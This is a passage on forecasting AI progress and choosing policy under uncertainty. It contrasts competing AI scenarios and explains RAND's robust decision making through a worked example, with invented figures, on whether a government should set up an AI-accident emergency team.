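The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month as AI 2027. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing better methods, developing products and adopting them, and argue that each has its own limits on how fast it can happen. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in hospitals.

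Their account is less detailed than AI 2027 and harder to refute. If AI has transformed few industries by 2030, they will have been right, but so will almost anyone who expected slow change. Their list of speed limits is more useful, because observers can check each one separately. If hospitals began to let AI treat patients without supervision within a year of each new model, that would be evidence against their view long before 2050.

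The two sides disagree less than their stories suggest. In a joint article in late 2025, they agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built a much stronger general AI, and that such an AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They disagree mostly about whether and when such an AI will arrive and spread. The concrete stories helped clarify this disagreement, because each side could point to the event at which it expected the other's account to fail.

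Official bodies avoid choosing a single scenario. In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set out four broad paths to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts writes for governments, likewise treated a slowdown, steady progress and rapid acceleration as plausible. These scenarios avoid false precision, but they cover nearly everything that could happen, so a minister who reads them still needs some way to choose a policy.

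### Choosing a policy without knowing the future

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed a method for this problem, called robust decision making. They set it out in a 2003 book on planning for the next hundred years. Instead of asking which future is most likely and choosing the best policy for it, the planner works through these steps:

1. List the available policies and the quantities nobody can predict well.
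2. Use a computer model to test every policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of those quantities.
3. For each future, calculate the regret of each policy, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future.
4. Pick out a policy whose regret is tolerable in most futures, and find the conditions under which it still fails badly.
5. Change the policy to deal with those conditions, then test it again.

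In the fourth step, a planner can build scenarios by grouping the futures in which a policy fails and describing what they have in common. Each scenario then starts from a weakness in the plan rather than from a prediction.

For example, a government could set up an emergency team for AI accidents now or wait until the team seems necessary. The table gives invented figures for the total cost in billions of dollars, including damage from accidents.

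| Policy | AI stalls | AI continues at today's pace | AI accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 6 | 50 | 30 |
| Prepare now | 3 | 5 | 20 | 3 |

The team wastes $3 billion if AI stalls, but waiting costs $30 billion more than preparing if AI accelerates. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should therefore prepare, and it can decide this without estimating how likely each scenario is.

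Rough probabilities can help too. Suppose forecasters agree on a 50% chance that AI continues at today's pace but disagree about how to divide the rest. If *f* is the chance that AI accelerates, the expected cost of waiting is 3 + 50*f* and the expected cost of preparing is 4 + 17*f*. Preparing has the lower expected cost whenever *f* is above 1/33, or about 3%. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 40%, at least one of them must be badly wrong, but both should prepare.

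The conclusion depends on the costs in the table, which are also forecasts. If the team could reduce the damage from acceleration to $48 billion rather than $20 billion, preparing would be worthwhile only when *f* exceeded 20%, and the two forecasters would have to settle their disagreement. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the policy doesn't affect which future arrives. If the team's reports alarmed a rival government into speeding up its own research, preparing could make acceleration more likely.

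A detailed story can help with both problems, even if it has almost no chance of coming true. An official who writes out the accelerating future week by week has to say who would call the emergency team, what the team could legally shut down, and how the rival government would find out. If the team turns out to need a court order that takes a month, the $20 billion in the table is too low.
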